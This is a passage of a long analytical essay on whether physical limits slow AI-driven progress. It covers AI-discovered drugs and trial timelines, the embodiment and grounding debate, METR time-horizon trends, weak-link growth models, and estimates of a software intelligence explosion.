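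Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the clearest test of AI's ability to choose targets, because the company used AI to find both the molecule and the protein it blocks. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that over 12 weeks in the Phase IIa trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 ml more air on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3 ml. The trial split its 71 patients among three doses and a placebo, so this comparison rests on about 35 people. The Phase III trial will measure the same outcome over a year. Its lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the trial starts, under favorable conditions, according to Insilico Medicine (2026).

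As of November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, and the FDA should decide on it in early 2027. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that it completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients in 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for an approved drug that blocks the same protein. The result is strong evidence that the molecule works, but weaker evidence for AI's contribution because the original developer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Nimbus's research president rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) also mentions a rival pill for the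 same target with similar-looking results.

China's regulator went further in September 2026, when it conditionally approved Mprosevir, a COVID-19 drug. According to Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, a chemical screen of 49 billion compounds produced more than 100 candidates, and an AI model cut these to nine, of which six worked well in laboratory tests. The team took three and a half years to get from discovering the candidate to completing trials. AI did only part of the selection, and the trials could be short because mild COVID-19 usually runs its course within weeks.

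### Scannell's argument about laboratory models

In 2012 the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. But over the same period chemists had learned to make and test compounds far faster.

In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Jim Bosley argued that productivity depends mainly on predictive validity, which is how well a drug's result in a laboratory model, such as a cell test or a mouse, predicts its result in patients. A simplified version of their argument treats both results as bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$. If a company tests $N$ compounds and picks the one with the best laboratory score, its expected benefit in patients is

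$$\rho \times m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the highest score expected among $N$ compounds. Both results are measured in standard deviations above the average compound. The value of $m_N$ rises slowly, from 2.5 for 100 compounds to 4.9 for a million.

| Compounds tested | $\rho = 0.4$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

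With 10,000 compounds, raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 is worth about as much as testing 100 times as many compounds.

An AI model trained on mouse results mostly increases $N$. It lets a company score a million compounds without testing each one in mice, and it can average out some random error in the tests. But if a type of drug cures mice but not people, the model will still score it highly, just as a surrogate trained on DFT reproduces DFT's errors. Much the same applies to Robin's eye drug and Co-Scientist's liver drugs, because their success in cells is informative only to the extent that those cells predict how the drugs will work in patients.

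Data from people can raise $\rho$. Minikel and colleagues reported in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from trials to approval if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. AI could speed up the search for such links in genetic records. However, nobody can measure $\rho$ well for most diseases, because companies rarely give patients a drug that failed in the laboratory. Scannell's 2012 paper named other causes of the decline, including the growing stock of effective older drugs that each new one has to beat.

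### Early markers

Trials can finish sooner if doctors measure an early marker, such as a blood test result, instead of the outcome patients care about. This has worked well for HIV. Effective drugs lower the amount of virus in the blood within weeks, and patients with less virus live longer, so regulators could approve new drugs without waiting to count deaths.

The classic example of a misleading marker is irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. People who have them are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. Doctors prescribed the drugs on that basis until a randomized trial called CAST found that 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. A marker can mislead whenever a drug also affects the outcome in some other way, and detecting this requires trials long enough to measure the outcome itself.

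AI can produce new markers much faster than anyone can validate them. Insilico reports that rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six aging clocks, which are models that estimate age from molecules in the body. Nobody has yet shown that a drug that lowers these estimates lengthens life. AI can also help read established markers. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug trials, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies (Singh 2026, *AI in drug discovery*). The tool saves pathologists time but does not make the liver heal faster.

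### Human tissue and simulated patients

Lab-grown human tissue could predict patients' reactions better than animals do. In 2006 six volunteers in London suffered organ failure after taking the antibody TGN1412, although monkeys had tolerated 500 times the dose. Ewart and colleagues (2022) tested 27 drugs on small chips lined with human liver cells. The chips flagged 87% of the drugs that had injured patients' livers and none of the harmless ones. However, the company that makes the chips ran the study, and it included too few harmless drugs to measure the rate of false alarms well. A chip lasts weeks and contains one organ, so it is more useful for detecting toxic drugs than for studying a disease that develops over years.

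Simulated control groups reduce the number of patients a trial has to recruit. A model trained on past trials predicts how each new patient would do on placebo, and statisticians use the prediction to remove some of the natural variation between patients. If the predictions have a correlation of $r$ with the real outcomes, the trial needs about

$$n' = n\,(1 - r^2)$$

patients instead of $n$. With $r = 0.5$, a 320-patient trial could manage with 240. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022. It shortens recruitment but leaves the year of treatment as it was.

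Removing the real control group altogether further reduces the number of patients a trial needs, but it is much riskier. In the 1990s, women with breast cancer who received very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone-marrow transplant seemed to live longer than earlier patients. Randomized trials then found little or no benefit. Doctors had been choosing healthier women for the treatment, and a model trained on such records could lead researchers to overestimate a treatment's benefit in the same way.

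### Adaptive trials and changes in the rules

In an adaptive trial, researchers follow a plan for changing the trial as results come in, for instance by dropping a treatment that isn't working. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several COVID-19 treatments at once against a shared control group. It began in March 2020, and by June it had shown that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. Its main measure was deaths within 28 days, so results came quickly. For slower diseases, adaptive trials often rely on early markers and have the same weaknesses as other trials that use them. Researchers in the breast-cancer trial I-SPY 2 judged drugs by whether tumors had disappeared by the time of surgery, and they identified a combination of veliparib and carboplatin as promising. A larger trial later found that adding veliparib to carboplatin had no benefit.

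Regulators can shorten their own part of the process. The FDA normally aims to review a new drug within 10 months of accepting the application, or six if it has priority. A pilot scheme begun in 2025 aims for one or two months. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *5 updates on FDA's expedited drug review activity*, the pilot's first approval was for Augmentin XR, which was an easy test because the drug is a form of a long-established antibiotic. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

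The United States is also moving away from some animal testing. A law passed in December 2022 removed the explicit requirement for animal tests before human trials, and in April 2025 the FDA published a plan to phase out many of these tests, starting with antibody drugs. Dropping a six-month monkey study would shorten a ten-year process by 5% at most. The change could matter far more if the human-tissue tests that replace animal tests have a higher $\rho$.

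## Whether general AI progress depends on a body

The claim that general AI needs a body is about what an AI system itself can understand, whereas a drug trial takes years however capable the system that designed the drug. If a machine cannot understand the world without physical experience, progress in software, mathematics and writing should eventually stall until robots catch up. Several well-known arguments support this claim, and each implies something different about what a model trained on text cannot do.

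### Brooks on acting before reasoning

In the 1980s, most AI programs kept a detailed internal model of the world and reasoned about it before acting. In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks (1991) argued for starting with action instead. He built mobile robots out of layers that connected sensors directly to motors. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. No layer kept a map, yet the robots got around ordinary offices without supervision.

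Brooks concluded from an evolutionary argument like Moravec's that language and reasoning would be fairly simple to add once a machine could cope with the physical world. Developers have since built fluent language models first, so the order he expected was not necessary.

In *Intelligence without Robots*, his 1993 reply to Brooks, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that even researchers who want to study complete agents in real environments do not need robots, because an operating system or a database is also a real environment and experiments in it cost far less. Developers now train AI agents in much this way, by letting them write and run software.

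### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. An adult who speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as codebreakers do with lost scripts. Harnad thought nobody could learn a first language this way, because every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols.

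His solution was to connect a basic set of words to the senses. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes by sight can then learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes", without ever seeing one. On this account, a machine needs direct experience to learn some words but can learn the rest from text.

Harnad aimed his objection at software that manipulates symbols by explicit rules, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out. He thought neural networks might connect those symbols to the senses. Language models are neural networks, but a model trained only on text has no sensory input, so a version of his objection still applies. *The Vector Grounding Problem* answers that version by arguing that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to refer to things in the world. The original objection still has defenders, and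 *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still treats text as ungrounded.

Harnad returned to the problem in *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes a long conversation with GPT-4. He distinguishes a machine that can converse like a person from one that can also do what a person does with objects, and holds that only the second would connect its words to the world directly. Machines have come close to the first standard. In a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Five minutes is far short of the lifetime of testing Harnad had in mind, but the result is much better than the dictionary comparison would suggest.

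### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) illustrated the problem with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, though it has never seen anything they write about. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them.

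The octopus can keep up small talk, but when the woman on the other island sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with something vague, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give her useful advice. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

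Bender and Koller added two tests that are easier to run. One is to train a model on Java programs, with no examples of what the programs do, and then ask it for a program's output. The other is to train a model on English text and on photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They expected both models to fail, however much data the models had.

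Part of their claim follows from a definition. They take meaning to be a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

which pairs expressions $E$ with the intentions $I$ that people use them to convey. A text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that nothing in it reveals the pairing. No test score can refute a claim of this kind. Bender and Koller say as much about translation: if a model trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, they would infer that accurate translation does not require understanding. For the pace of AI progress, what matters is their prediction about behavior, which tests can refute.

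### A child's eyes and a model's text

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, bases his argument on quantity. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about 10 bytes a second. The child has therefore received about

$$2\times10^{6} \times 10 \times 5.8\times10^{7} \approx 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

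A large language model of the time was trained on about 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or $2\times10^{13}$ bytes. By these figures, the child has seen about 50 times as much data. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

The multiple depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. By 2025 LeCun was assuming one byte a second for each fibre and comparing the child with a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, which makes the two amounts about equal. Bytes are also a poor measure of learning, since most of what the eye sends at one moment repeats what it sent the moment before. The choice of unit largely determines the result. Goldberg, counting in hours, found that language models have vastly more data than robots, while LeCun, counting in bytes, found that children have more data than language models.

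LeCun's argument also does not imply that AI needs a body, since a camera can record what a child sees and the internet already holds a great deal of video.

### How the predictions have fared

The predictions about behavior have mostly failed. Current language models give sensible advice about bears. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, GPT-3.5 was answering questions like this correctly.

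In PIQA, a broader test, the test-taker chooses between two methods for doing an everyday physical task, such as separating an egg yolk with a plastic bottle. When Bisk and colleagues introduced it in 2019, people scored 95% and the best model 77%. Two years later, Lourie and colleagues reported 90% for a model trained only on text.

Models have also learned to predict what code does. Gu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 short functions in Python, another programming language, and it worked out the correct output 81% of the time. This test differs slightly from the one Bender and Koller proposed, because public code comes with examples of inputs and outputs. They had anticipated such examples, which they called partial grounding, but thought developers would have to equip a model specially to use them, whereas ordinary training on text seems to have been enough.

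Schnaus and colleagues (2025) came close to the photograph test. They used one network trained on images and another trained on text to try to match pictures to words without labelled pairs. Their method relies on patterns of similarity. Pictures of cats resemble pictures of dogs more than pictures of lorries, and the word "cat" is used more like "dog" than like "lorry". On small sets of categories, these patterns were often enough to find the right matches. This task is much easier than counting jumping dogs, but the result shows that text and images share structure that a program can use to connect them.

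None of this fairly tests Bender and Koller's thought experiment, in which an octopus learns only from two people's messages. Developers also train most current models on labelled images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code, all of which Bender and Koller would accept as some form of grounding. But none of those sources requires the model to have a body.

### Colour and space in text

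Models might answer correctly by repeating memorised sentences, so researchers have also checked whether the models' internal representations reflect the structure of the physical world. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared text-trained models' representations of colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. Colours that look alike to people tended to have similar representations in the models, though the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones.

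Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could connect words to something outside language. They gave GPT-3 a few examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes, or directions such as "left" with positions on a grid, and then asked about new cases. The largest version of the model often answered correctly. It did better when the researchers rotated the whole grid or colour space than when they assigned the names at random, which suggests that it was using the relations between words and not just memorised codes. However, the model received the colours only as numbers and had never seen them.

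Models can also learn where places are from text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed the names of thousands of places to Llama 2, a model trained on text, and recorded its internal activity. A simple linear formula could then estimate the latitude and longitude of places not used to fit it. This shows that the model's activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues found better evidence of use in a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. When they altered its internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to match the altered position.

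The text presumably has this structure because the people who wrote it had seen the world they described. A model can therefore benefit from people's physical experience without having a body, much as Harnad's reader learns about zebras from someone who has seen a horse.

### People born without sight or hands

Children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason normally, though LeCun's comparison suggests they should be at an enormous disadvantage, since almost all of the bytes he counts come through the eyes. Landau and Gleitman (1985) studied a blind girl who understood "look" to mean exploring with her hands when it applied to her, and using their eyes when it applied to other people.

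Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked blind and sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The two groups agreed well on size and shape and agreed least on colour, although colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer what animals look like from knowing what kind of animal they are, rather than remembering descriptions. In a later study, Kim and colleagues found that blind and sighted adults gave much the same explanations for why objects have their colours and made similar predictions about unfamiliar objects.

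This is strong evidence against the need for vision but weak evidence against the need for a body, because blind people can still touch, walk and talk to others. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) tested another part of the claim and found that people born with missing or severely shortened arms recognised and interpreted other people's hand movements as well as anyone else did. Everyone in such studies still has a body, so studies of people cannot settle whether a machine needs one.

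### Tests with pictures and video

Knowledge learned from text helps less when a model has to interpret a physical scene itself. The table gives results from three tests of models that accept images or video.

| Test | What it asks | People | Models tested at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (December 2024) | Distances, sizes and layout, from a video of a room | 79% | 45% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
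| MMSI-Bench (May 2025) | Combining several photographs of a scene | 97% | 41% (OpenAI's o3) |
| IntPhys 2 (June 2025) | Which video shows a physically impossible event | nearly 100% | mostly about 50%, which is chance |

The gaps were large in 2025, but they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which are far more capable in general. The gaps can also close without a robot. By late 2025, training on millions of extra spatial questions had brought SenseNova-SI, a fairly small model, to 68.7% on VSI-Bench. Some of that gain may be spurious, because researchers from the group behind VSI-Bench later showed that a model could guess many of the answers without watching the video.

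Models can also learn some physics from video alone. Garrido and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of the robot-planning model V-JEPA 2, on an earlier and easier version of IntPhys. V-JEPA had learned only by predicting hidden parts of videos. The researchers showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one in which something impossible happened, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. In 98% of the pairs, its predictions were further off for the impossible video. Even a version trained on a single week of video, about 1% of LeCun's 16,000 hours, did better than chance.

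### Whether digital progress has slowed

AI progress in digital work has sped up, when it should be slowing if the lack of a body were already holding it back. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best scores of ordinary language models rose by 6 points a year. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the record has risen by 14 points a year. The latest record in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 was 162.5, set in June by Claude Fable 5.

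The two rates rest on only 10 and 13 record-setting models, but the difference is large. Developers train reasoning models largely by trial and error on problems that a computer can check, which is closer to Etzioni's proposal than to Brooks's. The index cannot show whether models with bodies would have improved even faster. It also wouldn't reveal much about a weakness in handling objects, since its benchmarks are digital.

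Some weaknesses that seem to come from a lack of physical experience also appear in purely digital tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models get better at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly. The results suggest that models struggle to improve this way. If the same models had been controlling robots, observers might have wrongly attributed this weakness to the robots.

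### Comparing growth in digital and physical tasks

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has compared progress in different fields by using the time that tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed experts on a range of software tasks and recorded which ones each model completed. They then fitted a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

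where $t$ is the time a task takes a person and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The constant $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon was about 110 minutes for o3, and had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

In July 2025 METR extended the method to nine other benchmarks, using human times where they existed and estimating them elsewhere.

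| Field | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | about 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving, with Tesla's software | roughly similar to software | about 20 months |

If the horizon doubles every 20 months, it grows 1.5-fold in a year and takes five and a half years to grow tenfold. With a doubling time of seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year and tenfold in just under two years.

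The driving estimate is the only physical trend in the table, and its data is poor. Volunteers reported how far their cars went before they had to take over, but drivers differ in when they take over and which roads they choose, and the figures cover only one company's cars. METR also included RLBench, which tests jobs such as opening a drawer, but only with a simulated robot arm. People would finish most of these jobs in seconds, so the test covers too short a range of task times to give a useful trend.

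A horizon also means something different for driving. An hour of driving is the same task over and over, so if takeovers happen at a steady rate, the chance of going for a time $t$ without one is

$$P = 2^{-t/h}$$

By this measure, Dyna's napkin-folding robot had a horizon of over three hours, because it failed about once every five hours. That doesn't mean it could do a three-hour job like a programmer's, in which the last hour's work depends on the first. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on METR's method, questions whether the measure suits comparisons across many fields.

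Horizons vary widely even among digital tasks, so a short horizon is not a sign that a task needs a body. Epoch AI cites OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time completed just over 40%, even though models could already do much longer programming tasks.

Newer figures have not filled the gap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the software horizon of one 2026 model at 16 hours or more, the most its tasks can reliably measure. Those tasks still mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The evidence suggests that progress is slower in physical tasks, but it is too limited to show how much slower.

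### Reasoning about the world and acting in it

A model without a body can reason well about the physical world and still be unable to act in it. In Physical Intelligence's air-fryer test, the robot did much better once a person supplied the steps, which shows that one machine can be better at carrying out a task than at planning it. The right order of steps is the kind of thing a model can learn from text, but the robot could follow them only because it had trained on recordings of robots moving.

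People, too, can know how to do a task without having the skill to do it. Most of the beginners in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not succeed, even with advice from language models. A language model can explain how to hold a pipette, but a person or robot still has to practise using one.

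## How physical limits affect the pace of overall progress

Weak links are necessary inputs that are hard to replace with other inputs, and they can limit a whole economy as well as a single research project. How much they would hold back growth from AI depends on how hard they are to replace and how fast their supply can grow.

### The weak-link formula

Suppose that output $Y$ depends on a digital input $d$, such as analysis and design, and a physical input $p$, such as machines and hands. Both equal 1 today, and they combine as

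$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/d + 0.5/p}$$

If $d$ doubles while $p$ stays at 1, output rises by a third. As $d$ grows without limit, the term $0.5/d$ approaches zero and output approaches only twice its original level, which is the limit Amdahl's law gives for a process that is half digital.

A car factory without tires cannot make cars, however many engines it has. Other inputs, such as gas and electricity for heating a home, easily replace each other, so plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. In the extreme case, the formula becomes $Y = 0.5d + 0.5p$, and more $d$ always raises output.

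Economists measure how easily inputs replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, firms use about $\sigma$% more of it relative to the other. The general formula is

$$Y = \left(0.5\,d^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + 0.5\,p^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

and the first formula is the case where $\sigma = 0.5$. The table shows output when $p$ stays at 1.

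| Digital input | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Output has a ceiling whenever $\sigma$ is below 1. Its height also depends on how much physical work the process needs. If the physical input had a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the ceiling in the first formula would be 10 instead of 2.

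### Evidence from past automation

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed case that weak links will slow growth. It models the economy as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary, and sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, at 0.3. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti reason that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because those estimates include firms' ability to shift more tasks to machines.

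Their other evidence is how much businesses spend on computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing replaced other inputs easily, firms should have bought so much of it that its share of income rose. That share has instead fallen in the United States since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Better machines therefore help most when they take over more tasks. The figure is rough because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated and when. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs first, and defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox,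 which Narayanan considers untested.

If AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years, the model projects growth of only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Even in that case, incomes become infinite only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a simple example of a weak link. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

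Choosing the matrix is a mental task, but the model does not separate mental tasks from physical ones. Its weak links are the tasks people still do. If AI learns to choose the matrix too, physical work would make up a larger share of those tasks.

Critics mostly accept the formula but dispute how quickly machines will take over tasks. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040, a rate that doubles an economy in less than six years. The blogger expects at least 30%, which doubles it in less than three, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks in production.

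The historical evidence makes a low $\sigma$ plausible for an economy where people do most tasks, but it cannot show how soon AI will take over those tasks. The value of $\sigma$ would matter much less if machines could do every task.

### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) accepts that physical limits are real but expects AI to find ways around many of them. As chief executive of Anthropic, he has a commercial interest in the question. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how far extra intelligence would help with each kind of problem, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence.

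Several things would limit those returns. Cells take time to grow, some data does not exist yet, and chaotic systems are hard to predict. Laws and people's habits change slowly, and nothing can break the laws of physics. Amodei expects these factors to severely limit intelligence at first. Later, AI could develop a cell test that replaces an animal experiment, or design an instrument that collects the missing data. In the weak-link formula, AI would raise $p$ or reduce its weight.

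His main example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene editor CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for these reasons:

- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.
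- Many could have come earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor.
- Successful projects were often small and poorly funded, so money was not the main obstacle.
- Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

Amodei concludes that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very skeptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These cases differ because some experiments have to be done in sequence. If a treatment needs five successive rounds of year-long experiments, a million copies of an AI model cannot finish it in one year, but they could develop thousands of treatments in parallel over five years.

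The argument is strongest for discoveries that needed only a new idea about existing facts. It is weaker as a forecast of overall progress, because a discovery that looks overdue in hindsight may have been one of many ideas that seemed equally promising at the time, and someone would have had to test them all. Other readers think Amodei is too cautious. One of them, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, doubts that anyone can be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable.

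### Automating research or automating everything

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI that most of the economic value of AI will come from automating ordinary work, not research. They reasoned that formal research explains only a modest part of past productivity growth, and that much of the rest came from building and using more equipment. They also argued that a system that could do everything a research laboratory does, including the bench work, could do most other jobs too. Broad automation would therefore arrive at about the same time as automated research and affect far more of the economy.

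Jones and Tonetti's 1950 calculation supports part of this, since most of the growth they measure came from machines spreading to new tasks. But past research budgets may understate what research is worth, because other firms copy a discovery without paying for it. The order could also differ from the one Erdil and Barnett expect. If the research that matters most can be done on a computer, AI could automate it years before robots can cook or repair a roof. Research on AI itself is the most likely to fit that description.

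### Whether AI research escapes the limit

AI research needs no wet laboratory, so some researchers expect it to accelerate without being held back by slow physical experiments. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought argued in 2025 that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a company could run huge numbers of copies on the chips it already has. The copies would find more efficient algorithms, which would let the same chips run more and better copies. Eth and Davidson call the possible result a software intelligence explosion.

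Improvements also become harder to find, and whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose each doubling of the total research done so far doubles the software's efficiency $r$ times. If $r = 2$, the software becomes four times as efficient, so research proceeds four times as fast. The next doubling takes twice as much research but only half as long. If $r = 0.5$, research becomes only 1.4 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

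In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are judgments based on a model with very uncertain inputs.

The main objection is that AI researchers do run experiments, which take chips, electricity and time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) counts this among the strongest objections to the idea. One estimate puts 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 into experiments and other work besides final training runs. A simple model of research effort $R$ is

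$$R = K^{2/3} L^{1/3}$$

where $K$ is the computing available for experiments and $L$ is the number of researchers, human or AI. A thousand times as many researchers with the same chips would then produce only ten times as much effective research. According to a forum summary of Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an adjustment of this kind cuts $r$ to about a third and puts it below 1.

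The exponents in that model are guesses, and nobody has measured $\sigma$ for AI research well. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but their results were inconclusive. It is unclear whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. If small experiments are enough, more efficient algorithms let researchers run more of them on the same chips, and the limit loosens as progress continues.

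### Is the feedback self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how strong the feedback is now. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue without any growth in chips or human researchers. In their model it requires

$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{return to research}} \times \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{help from better AI}} \times \underbrace{6.5}_{\text{gain from better algorithms}} > 1$$

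The first number is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort both seemed to be tripling every year, so the ratio is about 1. The last number comes from the relationship between training computation and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The unknown, $\varepsilon$, is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on that index. It must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%.

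For the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the gain per point was about

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09$$

or 9%. The feedback would therefore be a little over half as strong as it needs to be. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research about 12 times as productive.

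Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because coding is only part of research. However, the figure appears to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a shorter note by two of the paper's authors, adds that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming and that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

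A weak link could also sit inside the research. Cunningham and colleagues give an example in which total efficiency $A$ depends on two algorithms that a model needs:

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If AI is good at improving only the second, then $A$ cannot exceed $A_1$, and the acceleration soon ends. AI may be better at speeding up a program, which a computer can test immediately, than at designing a new architecture, which requires an expensive training run to evaluate.

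Some algorithmic improvements may also work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for the largest models than for small ones. If good algorithms generally work this way, a company whose supply of chips stopped growing would soon stop benefiting from better ones. The pattern may instead reflect what researchers have chosen to work on, since companies that expect to have more chips have little reason to develop algorithms that work well with fewer.

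AI research therefore avoids many physical steps but still depends on the supply of chips and power. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, much faster than the supply of almost any other physical input. Local opposition can slow this growth, and it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes its forecast conditional on "enough compute" and describes AI that designs its successor as "not inevitable".

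### Mathematics as a comparison

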